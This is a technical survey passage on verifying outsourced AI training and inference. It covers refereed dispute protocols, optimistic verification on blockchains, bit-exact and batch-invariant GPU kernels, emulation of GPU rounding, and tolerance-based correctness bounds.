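Hashing the state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 15 seconds on a CPU, so hashing it after every step would add 33 hours to a run of 8,000 steps. The providers therefore save and hash only N checkpoints, evenly spaced over the run. If their final hashes differ, the referee compares the N hashes and finds the first interval in which the runs differ. Both providers then rerun that interval from the last agreed checkpoint and save N more closely spaced checkpoints inside it. The referee and providers repeat this until the interval is a single step.

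With 8,000 steps and N = 20, the checkpoints are 400 steps apart. The providers rerun 400 steps and hash every twentieth, then rerun 20 steps and hash each one. Together with one more run of the disputed step for the second phase, this comes to 421 steps, or 5.3% of the job. In general the share is

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1),

which Arun and colleagues give as under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100.

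Saving more checkpoints reduces recomputation but takes more storage. Storing the 8-billion-parameter model's weights in FP32 takes a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100. Restarting from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer state, which is twice as large as the weights, so a provider needs about three times as much storage in total.

### From one training step to one operator

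The referee now knows which training step is in dispute. To redo that step, it would still have to receive a checkpoint of many gigabytes and run the whole model, so the second phase narrows the dispute to a part of the step.

A computational graph lists a model's operators and shows which results feed into which. Verde extends the graph to cover the backward pass and the weight update, and puts the operators in a fixed order where each one comes after those it depends on. Both providers rerun the disputed step and write a record for every operator. The record lists the operator and its settings, the operators it receives data from and sends data to, and the hashes of all its input and output tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions).

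Each provider hashes its records and sends the whole list of hashes to the referee, without a binary search. The referee first checks that the list produces the Merkle root that the provider gave for this step in the first phase, which prevents a provider from changing its story between phases. It then finds the first position at which the two lists differ and asks both providers for the full record there. The records can differ in three ways:

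- **The graph.** The providers disagree about which operator belongs there or how it is connected. The referee has the client's description of the model and looks up the answer.
- **An input.** The providers list different hashes for the same input tensor. If the tensor comes from the checkpoint at the start of the step, the referee asks for a Merkle proof that it belongs there, which only the honest provider can give. If it comes from an earlier operator, the providers have already agreed on that operator's record, so the referee opens it and sees which hash it lists as an output.
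- **An output.** The providers agree on the operator and its inputs but claim different results. Only here does the referee have to calculate anything. It receives the input tensors, whose hashes both sides accept, runs the operator and sees whose output matches.

If a single operator is still too large for the referee to recompute, the providers can split it into smaller ones and continue the search. According to Arun and colleagues, the largest operator in most language models is a matrix multiplication in the attention layer, which can be split into matrix-vector products that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory. They estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computation and communication required to redo the step. Their benchmarks time RepOps, the arithmetic library Verde depends on to make different GPUs produce the same bits, but not a complete dispute.

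The providers do most of the computation. At least two of them have to run the job, which doubles the computation even if everyone is honest. Arun and colleagues put the total, including the slower arithmetic, at less than ten times the computation of an ordinary run, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof. Proofs have become far more efficient since that comparison from early 2025, but refereed delegation still takes much less computation. It also requires two independent parties who both have the weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret would have to share them with a competitor or an auditor.

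If all k providers are dishonest, Verde exposes k − 1 of them and accepts the last one's wrong answer. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of providers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as providers renting machines in the same data centre might.

### From training steps to generated tokens

Arun and colleagues say that the protocol extends directly to inference, but they describe it only for training. Anchuri and colleagues present a refereed protocol for inference alongside their random-path check. The refereed protocol uses two servers, and its number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size.

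In Verde's terms, one step of inference is the forward pass that produces one token, together with the sampler's choice under an agreed seed. The weights don't change, so one commitment to them covers every step. The state is the text so far and the KV cache. Since each token only adds entries to the cache, the provider can hash the new entries and extend its Merkle tree instead of hashing everything again. A reply of 2,048 tokens at 4,096 operators per token runs about 8.4 million operators. Halving the disputed range each round would find the first difference in 23 rounds, 11 for the token and 12 for the operator.

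Comparing the replies reveals the first token that differs, but the error that caused it may have occurred much earlier. A provider that compresses its cache could have slightly wrong numbers from the third token onward and not pick a different token until the five-hundredth. If the state includes the cache, the search goes back to the third token. Alternatively, the rules could define the correct five-hundredth token as the result of a single prefill pass over the preceding text, which both providers agree on. Only that pass would then be in dispute, and nobody would need to hash the cache, but prefill and decode would have to give identical bits, which they ordinarily don't.

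The providers must also decide what to compare first. If they compare only the finished text, a compressed model that happens to produce the same words causes no dispute. That is acceptable to a customer who cares only about this answer, but less so to an evaluator who wants to know which model is running. Comparing commitments to the whole trace would expose the compressed model even when the words match.

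### Accepting an answer unless somebody objects

Running every job twice is wasteful if most providers are honest. In optimistic verification, only one provider has to run the job, and its answer becomes final unless somebody who has rerun the job objects within the challenge period. If somebody does, the provider and the challenger play the same search game.

In the systems that use this method, the referee is usually a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that every computer in the network runs so that all of them accept the outcome. This repetition leaves the referee with very little computing power. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Agatha* that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of integers on Ethereum would use up 200 blocks' worth of computation, or about 40 minutes of the whole network's capacity, whereas a cheap laptop did it in 0.39 seconds.

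TrueBit was an early design of this kind. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, replaced the client's own referee with Ethereum and let any stranger act as provider or challenger. They illustrate the game with a matrix product. Suppose the provider claims

(1 2 | 3 4) × (5 6 | 7 8) = (19 22 | 43 51),

although the last entry should be 50. The challenger names that entry and publishes the running totals of its sum: 0, then 0 + 3 × 6 = 18, then 18 + 4 × 8 = 50. The provider must point to a false step among them. There is none, so whichever one it picks, the contract does one multiplication and one addition and rules for the challenger.

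For general programs, TrueBit simulates a simple processor and searches its history for the first disputed instruction. Teutsch and Reitwießner analyze the method by counting rounds and data instead of timing runs. By their formula, with 256-bit hashes, the last round of a dispute over a machine with 4 GB of memory would write about 4.5 KB to the ledger. They caution that a dispute adds so much work for the parties that some tasks may be feasible to compute but not to dispute.

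TrueBit also does not rely on somebody honest always checking. It argues that in a large public system, nobody is likely to donate computing time out of loyalty. It assumes that everyone wants to make money, so it plants deliberate errors in about one in every thousand tasks and offers prizes to those who find them.

### From TrueBit to language models

The earlier systems, which simulate a processor, forbade floating-point numbers and parallel threads to guarantee that everyone gets the same result. Zheng and colleagues estimate that this would have made neural networks about 620 times slower on average. Their system, Agatha, lets the provider and challenger run the network normally, except that both must use arithmetic that gives identical bits on every machine. It uses integers for the large matrix operations and a fixed order of calculation for the rest.

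Agatha also has the parties search first through the network's operators, as in Verde's second phase, and then through the individual additions and multiplications inside the disputed operator. The contract only has to carry out one basic operation, of 18 possible kinds, such as adding two FP32 numbers. Searching the operators first means the parties list the basic operations of only one operator. VGG16, the largest of the image classifiers tested, has 186 operators but 30 billion basic operations, and a list of all of them would take more than 600 GB. Agatha's Merkle trees have 32 branches at each node instead of two, which Zheng and colleagues found to give the lowest fees.

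The average slowdown over ordinary inference was 3% on three image classifiers. An undisputed result cost as much in fees as three simple Ethereum payments, and a dispute over VGG16 carried through to the end cost about as much as 86 payments. Running VGG16 on the blockchain itself would have cost as much as 4.3 million payments. These networks are tiny by present standards (the largest is 133 MB) and produce one answer in one pass, so the figures don't show what a dispute over a long generated reply would cost.

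opML brought the method to language models. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, keep Agatha's search over operators but settle the disputed operator on a simulated general-purpose processor. The simulated processor can also run everything around the network, such as splitting text into tokens and choosing the next one, which Agatha couldn't handle. It can address only 4 GB of memory, while a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes about 26 GB, so opML loads each piece of data when an instruction needs it and discards it afterwards. The parties can run the model in 32 GB of memory on an ordinary PC without a GPU.

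The two-phase search also shrinks the Merkle trees, which cover about m + n states instead of m × n for n operators of m instructions each. With 4,096 operators of ten million instructions each, that is about ten million states instead of 41 billion. Conway and colleagues expect the search to be tens or hundreds of times faster than one run entirely on the simulated processor, because a GPU can do the first phase. They estimate this speed-up from the design and report no timed disputes, and Anchuri and colleagues criticize the paper for having no experiments.

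Conway and colleagues also compare needing one honest validator with needing an honest majority. If ten validators are each dishonest with a probability of one half, the chance that at least one is honest is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, while the chance of an honest majority is only 38%. But these figures assume that the validators' choices are independent, which may not be true on a network where one person can register under all ten names.

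### How long an answer stays provisional

The challenge period must be long enough for somebody to notice the answer, rerun the job and record an objection on the ledger. Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) say in *Game of Coding* that these periods often last several days, because congestion or deliberate censorship can delay an honest challenger's messages. Rerunning a chatbot's reply takes seconds or minutes, so nearly all of the period is there to allow for such delays.

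Dishonest challengers can extend the wait. Each of them can start a baseless dispute, and the answer stays open until the referee has settled them all. Zheng and colleagues show that, with m parties, a verdict on a false answer arrives within

T + m × D,

where T is the challenge period and D is the longest that one dispute can last. For a correct answer the bound is T + (m − 1) × D. With a one-hour period, ten parties and disputes of up to two hours, a correct answer could stay open for 19 hours. Delay can be profitable in itself. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe someone who stands to lose 1,000 units of currency when a result arrives, and who submits a false result at the risk of a 10-unit deposit to postpone the loss.

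Conway and colleagues suggest shortening disputes by letting the referee check a cryptographic proof of many steps at once. If the referee can check 64 steps and the parties split the interval eight ways, a search over 4,096 steps takes two rounds instead of 12. They think this could make confirmation almost instant. That seems too optimistic, because a faster dispute shortens D but not the time a challenger needs to redo the work and get a challenge to the referee.

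They also point out that an optimistic result can become final before a full cryptographic proof would be ready. This was a good argument before Anthropic's FlashProve, but for the short conversations FlashProve can handle, a proof arrives well before a challenge period of any useful length ends.

### What a late verdict is worth

A challenge period works well for payments because the ledger can hold the money until the period ends and cancel the payment if a challenge succeeds. It also works for jobs whose results nobody needs immediately, such as a training run or a batch of test replies that an evaluator will analyse next week.

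A chatbot user reads the reply within seconds, so by the time a challenge succeeds, they may have followed the advice, or a program acting on the reply may have sent an email or deleted a file. The provider can lose its deposit and other customers can learn of the verdict, but this doesn't undo those actions. When a wrong reply could do serious harm, a user would do better to send the question to two providers at once and act only if the replies agree. This costs twice as much but takes no longer than a single reply unless there is a dispute.

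Challengers also need the model and its input, and Agatha and opML assume that every verifier can obtain both. For a private conversation, this requires either showing the prompt to strangers or relying on the few parties who already have it. Conway and colleagues propose running the first layers under a zero-knowledge proof, so that challengers receive intermediate activations instead of the text, but they describe this as weaker than full secrecy.

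Disputes are useful to an evaluator because they produce evidence that outsiders can check. Anyone with the two claims and the agreed inputs can rerun the disputed operator and reach the same verdict as the referee. A failed fingerprint comparison instead requires others to trust the verifier's hardware, calibration and threshold. An undisputed answer comes with no such evidence, since it may have survived its challenge period only because nobody checked it.

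## Making honest machines agree to the last bit

Refereed delegation and optimistic verification compare hashes, so they work only if honest machines produce identical bits. Exact agreement would also simplify the other checks, because the verifier would need no calibration or tolerance. With a shared sampling seed, text from a smaller model would fail at the first token that differed from the promised model's output.

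Engineers can either change the software so that its results don't depend on the machine or the batch, or leave it alone and record each run's conditions so that somebody can recreate them.

### The same order of addition on every GPU

Verde, the refereed protocol of Arun and colleagues, relies on RepOps ("reproducible operators"), a library that carries out floating-point operations in the same order on every machine. They adopt the approach from RepDL, a library that Microsoft released in 2023, and extend it to language models. Each entry of a matrix product C = AB is a long sum, which RepOps always adds from left to right:

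Cᵢⱼ = ((Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ) + Aᵢ₃B₃ⱼ) + …

A GPU can calculate the entries of a matrix product in any order, or all at once, because no entry depends on another. Only the order in which each entry's terms are added affects the rounding. RepOps therefore spreads the entries over the GPU's cores but adds the terms of each entry one after another. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns still gives 16.8 million sums that can run in parallel. The library also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine.

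Small matrices have too few entries to keep the cores busy, so multiplying two 256 × 256 matrices takes about 200% longer than with PyTorch's standard kernels. For large matrices, the extra time settles at about 35% on an NVIDIA T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090. Running a whole 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 58% longer on an A100 with 40 GB of memory and 218% longer on a T4 with 16 GB. An 8-billion-parameter Llama took 98% longer on an A100 with 80 GB.

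These comparisons understate the overhead for a commercial service, because both sides ran in FP32. A service that uses bf16 needs half the memory for its weights and runs faster. RepOps supports only FP32, the format in which Arun and colleagues found that GPUs round most consistently. Fast bf16 matrix multiplication runs on tensor cores, which add several products at once in an order that differs between GPU generations. Cankaya notes that software can't change that order, so RepOps could not use tensor cores and still get the same bits on every GPU.

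RepOps also works only when each party runs the model on a single GPU, which excludes the largest models. Arun and colleagues leave support for several GPUs to future work. With the 2025 paper, they released a demonstration in which certain Llama models give the same bits on a CPU and a GPU, and they planned to turn the library into a Python module.

### Recording which way the provider rounded

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) let each machine add numbers in its own order, then use rounding to remove the differences this causes. Both parties compute in FP64 (52 mantissa bits) and round every layer's output to FP32 (23 bits). A difference in the last FP64 bit is about 500 million times smaller than one FP32 step, so rounding nearly always removes it. But a training run rounds so many values that the two machines'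 results sometimes fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When the team tried rounding alone, the models still diverged.

The provider therefore keeps a log of its rounding decisions. Suppose the results have to be whole numbers. The provider gets 6.501 and rounds to 7, while the verifier gets 6.499 and would round to 6. The verifier reads "up" in the provider's log and rounds to 7 as well.

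The verifier cannot always follow the provider's rounding direction. If the provider gets 7.001 and the verifier 6.999, both would normally round to 7, but a log entry of "down" would make the verifier round to 6. The provider therefore writes "ignore" whenever its value is close to a whole number, and the verifier rounds normally. If "close" means within a quarter, this works as long as the two machines' results differ by less than a quarter.

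Srivastava and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 and fine-tuned GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and every pairing of provider and verifier ended with identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. Packing five log entries into each byte reduced them to 1.6 bits each, but the log still came to about 20 MB for each GPT-2 training step. The verifier needed only 20 to 25 of the many millions of entries per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones. With much coarser rounding, the verifier needed no corrections in these tests, but it might still need them for other models.

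They tested only training, and the log would be large for inference. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, logging a single result per layer would take 26 KB per token, or about 52 MB for a 2,000-token reply. Real layers contain many intermediate results, which would make the log larger. TOPLOC's fingerprints for the same reply take 16 KB.

The log also leaves the provider some freedom. If the provider knows the verifier's GPU, it can work out the n values at which the verifier will follow the log, and choose among 2ⁿ slightly different results. With 21 such values in a step, that is about two million results. Srivastava and colleagues consider the risk small because every choice still requires training on the agreed data with the agreed settings, and the resulting models differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order. They leave open exactly what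 a provider could achieve this way.

Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences between machines stay in the low digits, and that the logs are large. They cite 18 MB per step for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, but the model in the experiment had only 117 million, so the larger one would need far more. A log also makes the second machine match the first, but two independent runs would still differ, so in a refereed dispute one party would have to run the job using the other's log.

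### Kernels that ignore the batch

Providers mostly need their results to stay the same when the server gets busy and batch sizes change, which is easier than getting the same results on different types of GPU. A kernel is batch-invariant if it computes the same bits for a request whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab identified three operations in a language model that need such kernels because they add up many numbers: normalization (rescaling a list of activations), matrix multiplication and attention.

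The lab's normalization kernel never splits a row among cores, even if a small batch leaves some of them idle. For matrix multiplication, the lab compiled one kernel configuration and used it for every matrix shape, which made the kernel about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library.

Attention is harder because each token's result is a sum over all earlier tokens, some of which may already be in the KV cache. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the 48. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens would fill four blocks, so the partial sums would differ. The lab's kernel writes the new tokens into the cache before adding, so the layout is always the same.

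During decode, a GPU usually splits one long attention sum among several cores. If four cores share 1,000 cached tokens, each gets 250, but a different number of cores would change the size of the pieces. The lab fixed the piece size at 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232 regardless of how many cores are free.

With these kernels, all 1,000 completions in the lab's test of Qwen3-235B were identical, whereas ordinary kernels had produced 80 different ones. The ordinary completions agreed for 102 tokens and then diverged on the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". The new kernels were slower, though the lab had not put much effort into optimizing them. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard vLLM and 42 seconds, or 62% longer, with the best version of the new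 kernels. Cankaya puts the slowdown at about 20%, but that figure covers only matrix multiplication.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports batch-invariant kernels for a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek wanted training and inference to produce the same bits, partly to make errors easier to trace. During decode, one attention kernel processes each sequence on a single core. When the last group of sequences is too small to fill the GPU, another kernel splits each sequence across several cores but adds the terms in the same order. DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS with its own library. It calls the overhead "minimal" overall and "negligible" for batch-invariant decoding, but gives no figures. Still, its kernels suggest that the 62% reflects a first attempt more than a fundamental limit.

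### Where the invariant modes still differ

The serving engines vLLM and SGLang now offer similar modes, and LMSYS says SGLang's builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these modes give identical logits when the server changes the batch size, splits prompts into chunks for prefill, uses decode instead of prefill, or reuses cached text from earlier requests. All the comparisons ran on one H200 GPU in bf16, and the table gives the number that matched bit for bit. FA3 and Triton are two implementations of attention.

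| Engine and mode | Batch (296) | Chunks (90) | Prefill and decode (384) | Cached text (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| vLLM, standard | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| vLLM, invariant, either attention | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | | | | |
| vLLM, standard | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
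| vLLM, invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |

The comparison of prefill and decode matters most to a verifier because it determines whether a single prefill pass can check a decoded reply. Three of the four invariant configurations would allow this with no tolerance for Llama, but none would for Gemma. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to recent tokens, and both engines' FA3 code uses the longest sequence in the batch to decide whether to mask older ones. That decision also changes how the kernel divides the work, so another user's long prompt can alter the rounding. Requiring exact matches from a Gemma provider using these configurations would therefore lead to false accusations.

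Qin and colleagues built their own engine, Vosti, and proved by computer that its results don't depend on these conditions. Vosti selects its kernels at startup and never switches, and it reuses cached values only when the preceding tokens are exactly the same. One set of proofs covers the scheduling and the cache, and a separate tool proves that pairs of kernel runs perform the same operations in the same order. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's invariant modes, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both engines' standard modes.

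The guarantee covers one GPU, a fixed configuration and models without mixture-of-experts layers, and it relies on the compiler and the hardware working correctly. It does not ensure that the answers are right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic. A verifier still has to establish that the provider ran the agreed model.

### One type of GPU for everyone

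EigenAI, a service from the blockchain company Eigen Labs, avoids differences between GPUs by allowing only one type in each deployment. According to *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), every request names the model, GPU type, driver version, sampling seed and exact software container, which the service identifies by its hash. Custom matrix kernels add numbers in a fixed pattern, and the service turns off operations whose order can vary.

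On two machines with H100 GPUs, 10,000 runs gave identical hashes of the prompts, logits and tokens. Changing the batch size by 20% or running other jobs on the same GPU did not affect the match. Replies took 1.8% longer than with NVIDIA's standard kernels. Hashes from an A100 and an H100 never matched, although the logits differed by only about one part in ten million.

That difference would be negligible in a fingerprint check, but EigenAI's verifiers vote on whether the bytes are equal, and a provider that loses the vote loses money. Anyone checking a provider therefore needs the same type of GPU as the provider. This requirement excludes many possible challengers, and a model served on several types of GPU needs a separate group of verifiers for each.

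Exact matching also means that a hardware fault can get an honest provider accused of cheating. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches to faulty memory, and the service now requires error-correcting memory. After 10,000 runs with no mismatch, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which would matter to a provider that answers millions of requests a day.

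### Ordinary software under recorded conditions

Cankaya changed nothing in the software. Cankaya is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and wants rival countries to be able to check each other's compliance with limits on AI development. Cankaya's paper won a Best Paper award at an ICML 2026 workshop on technical AI governance.

The tests used unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software on rented GPUs, without the settings that force deterministic behaviour. Prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. To compare decoding under different conditions, Cankaya made every run process the same tokens, so that one different token choice could not change the rest of the text. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in formats from bf16 down to INT4 (4-bit integers).

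Repeated runs gave identical bits when the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and number of GPUs sharing each matrix were all the same. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B ran ten times on each of seven GPU models, and each GPU model gave the same bits all ten times. The H100 and H200 gave the same bits as each other, as did two versions of the A100, but all other pairs gave different bits. Three mixture-of-experts models also gave identical bits on repeated runs, with contexts of about 120,000 tokens and several GPUs sharing each matrix.

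Only the size of the batch affected the result, not the text of the other requests in it. Even the size did not always matter. In decode, neighbouring sizes such as four and five sometimes gave the same bits. In prefill, the size had no effect once the sequences were longer than about 4,000 tokens.

The one exception was kernels that use atomic additions, in which many cores add to the same total in whatever order they finish. That order depends on things like memory delays and temperature, so nobody can record and repeat it. Cankaya found atomic additions in one of vLLM's kernels for INT4 weights. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the GPTQ format gave the same bits every time with vLLM's Marlin kernel, but its output varied between runs when Cankaya turned Marlin off and vLLM fell back on the kernel with atomic additions. The only other model that failed to repeat was Kimi-K2-Thinking,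 and Cankaya traced that to its INT4 weights as well. Atomic additions have become rare in inference, but the Kimi result shows that a verifier cannot assume they are absent.

### Predicting a GPU's rounding on a CPU

A verifier without the provider's type of GPU can simulate it in software. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and reproduces every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. For example, an A100 tensor core aligns a group of products to the largest one, keeps a 26-bit window, drops the bits below it and adds the rest as integers. Cankaya ran the chips' approximate exponential function on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4 GB table. The program also has to match the compiler's output, because the compiler sometimes merges a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding.

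The test model was Qwen3-4B. The program matched every value of the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that follows attention, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On an A100, it also matched all 71 million values compared for an attention block with 4,000 tokens. It matched the complete 36-layer model on an A100 too, but only for sequences of 32 and 250 tokens.

Most of these comparisons used kernels from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library. PyTorch normally calls cuBLAS, whose code is secret and which picks a kernel according to the matrix shape. On an L40 with 256 tokens, the results from cuBLAS and the CUTLASS version of the program differed in 71% of the values in one step. Cankaya then catalogued which kernel cuBLAS uses for each shape. With this catalogue, the program matched cuBLAS on the A100 and L40S at every length tested. On the H100, 37.9% of the values in one step still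 differed at 100 tokens, because cuBLAS had used a proprietary kernel that the program does not model. The mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens.

The method is exact for a small dense model in laboratory conditions. Cankaya has not emulated a mixture-of-experts model, the design most leading models use, but found no new kind of arithmetic in the code of one. Other researchers have measured how AMD's chips round, but nobody has yet built the rest of an emulator for them. Cankaya estimates that emulation takes at least ten times as much computation, so it suits small samples.

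Exact matching has the clearest advantage over a tolerance for details such as batch size. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100 and compared the results approximately, a wrong batch size produced a discrepancy only 1.03 to 1.08 times as large as the change of GPU alone did. Splitting matrices over a different number of GPUs was just as hard to detect. An exact emulation of the A100 would reveal both differences wherever they change the rounding.

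### Whether the noise is intrinsic

TAO, a protocol that accepts results within an error bound, treats nondeterminism as intrinsic to production GPU stacks, but Cankaya attributes most of it to unrecorded conditions.

Several measurements support TAO's position. Ordinary kernels give different answers to the same prompt under greedy decoding, and results from EigenAI's A100 and H100 never matched. Gemma's logits changed with the batch even in engine modes designed to prevent this, and at least one widely used INT4 kernel gives different results across identical runs.

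Every group that held the conditions fixed got identical results. Thinking Machines Lab repeated a matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got the same result each time. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a training run exactly on the same type of GPU, and the tests by Alves and colleagues and by Cankaya are consistent with this. Apart from those caused by atomic additions and faulty hardware, the discrepancies listed above can all be explained without randomness in the chip.

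Much of the dispute therefore concerns what counts as an input. If the same model and prompt should give the same answer on any machine, ordinary GPU inference is nondeterministic. If the GPU type and batch size also count as inputs, it is almost always deterministic. TAO's description is more practical for a customer who sees only the reply, because a verifier cannot recreate conditions that the provider has not disclosed. Cankaya's description fits an auditor with access to the provider's records. Cankaya's experiments also varied the conditions one at a time on rented machines, which is easier than reconstructing what happened on a busy commercial server after the fact.

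### What the provider has to disclose

Cankaya's list for exact matching has five items:

- the GPU model;
- the exact weights, in the number format used for serving;
- how the provider divides the model among GPUs, separately for prefill and decode;
- all software versions and any custom kernels;
- the batch size at every forward pass.

The first four rarely change. Recording the batch size adds one whole number per decode step. If the server mixes prefill and decode in the same pass, the provider also has to record which requests were in which phase and how long each sequence was. To recompute the tokens as well as the activations, the verifier needs the sampling settings and the seed.

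The tests by Qin and colleagues suggest that the list should be longer for servers that reuse cached text. With standard vLLM and Llama, only 3 of 14 replies that used cached text matched a fresh computation. The cached values may come from an earlier request that ran in a different batch. To reproduce the fifth reply in a conversation, a verifier may therefore have to recreate the batches that produced the first four. The provider could avoid this by recomputing the whole conversation each time, but it would lose the savings from the cache.

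Reproducing the recorded conditions also takes away the verifier's usual speed advantage. Prefill and decode round differently in ordinary engines, so an exact check must decode the reply again in a batch of the same size. For a 600-token reply from a batch of 64, that means 600 steps with 64 sequences each. The verifier can fill the other 63 places with any text, or check all 64 replies together and use about as much GPU time as the provider did. A forger faces the same obstacle, because a quick prefill pass can no longer produce activations that match the hash of an honest decode.

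Batch-invariant kernels that also give identical results in prefill and decode remove most of this work. The provider no longer has to record batch sizes, and the verifier can check a reply with one prefill pass. But because the results don't depend on batch size, a provider could add unreported requests to a batch without changing the results of the reported ones. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to monitor.

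## Accepting results within an error bound

Fixed kernels and recorded conditions both restrict how a provider can run its model. A dispute protocol could instead tolerate small differences. A challenger with a gaming GPU could then check a provider with an A100 while both use their ordinary kernels. Tolerating differences requires more than replacing "equal" with "nearly equal" in the search for the first step that differs.

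### When every step differs

Two honest parties with different GPUs would probably disagree at the first matrix product, and the search would end there. The referee, recomputing the product on a third machine, might get a result that matches neither of theirs. If the provider had cheated at operator 2,748, the search would end before reaching it.

With a tolerance, the search would ignore harmless differences, but two machines that each agree with a third can still disagree with each other. Suppose three machines compute 10.00, 10.04 and 10.08, and the tolerance is 0.05. The second agrees with both of the others, but the first and third disagree. Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) described this problem in fault-tolerant software, where several programs compute the same answer and vote on it, and noted that it gets worse as the number of programs grows. In a dispute, the three machines belong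 to the provider, the challenger and the referee, so the verdict can depend on which GPU the referee owns.

The search also depended on both parties starting the disputed step from the same state. If their states are only close, the outputs may differ because of the step itself or because of the starting states, and the referee has to decide whose state to use.

### Two thresholds instead of one

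A definition of correctness that allows for rounding needs room for borderline cases. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds, 0 < Δ₀ < Δ. Let y be the claimed result of a computation C on the input x.

- If |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, the verifier must accept an honest provider.
- If |y − C(x)| > Δ, the verifier must reject any provider with high probability.

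Between the thresholds, either verdict is allowed. C(x) is the exact mathematical result, so the definition doesn't favour any machine's way of rounding.

Das and colleagues build a proof system that meets this definition for computations made of additions and multiplications. Each check must allow a small error, and a cheating provider can use up that allowance at every step. Das and colleagues therefore set the tolerances by working backwards from the final check on the input, so that an output error above Δ almost always leaves an error too large for that check to accept. Their protocol extends the one in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, whose guarantee for long sums weakens as the tolerance of the checks grows relative to the provider's error. The guarantee from Das and colleagues covers the final output of the whole computation, but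 the number of digits it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

*TAO* (tolerance-aware optimistic verification; Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker definition of correctness that suits ordinary GPUs. It sets a tolerance for each operator instead of one for the final answer. The tolerances come from a mathematical bound on rounding errors and from measurements of how much real GPUs differ.

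### How far rounding can move a sum

The mathematical bound starts from the standard model of floating-point arithmetic. For any addition, subtraction, multiplication or division ∘, the computed result is

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in FP32. When a machine adds n terms from left to right, each term passes through at most n − 1 additions and picks up a factor (1 + δ) at each. A product of k such factors differs from 1 by at most

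γₖ = ku / (1 − ku),

so the computed sum ŝ and the exact sum s satisfy

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ₋₁ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

The error reaches this limit only if every rounding is as bad as possible and they all push in the same direction. Usually the errors partly cancel. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, assume that rounding errors are independent and average zero, and replace γₖ with

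γ̃ₖ(λ) = exp(λ√k · u + ku²/(1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√k · u.

The error of a product of k factors stays within this limit with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). TAO uses λ = 4, which gives a probability of at least 99.93%.

For a sum of 4,096 FP32 terms, k is 4,095, and the two limits are

γₖ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

γ̃ₖ(4) ≈ 4 × 64 × 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

The probabilistic bound is 16 times tighter than the deterministic one. Both are proportional to the sum of the terms' absolute values. If the terms have sizes around 1 and random signs, their absolute values add up to about 4,096, while the sum itself might be 50. The deterministic bound allows an error of 1.0, or 2% of the result, and the probabilistic bound allows 0.06. A provider who rounded this operator's result to bf16 would change it by up to 0.125, which would pass the deterministic check but could fail the probabilistic one.

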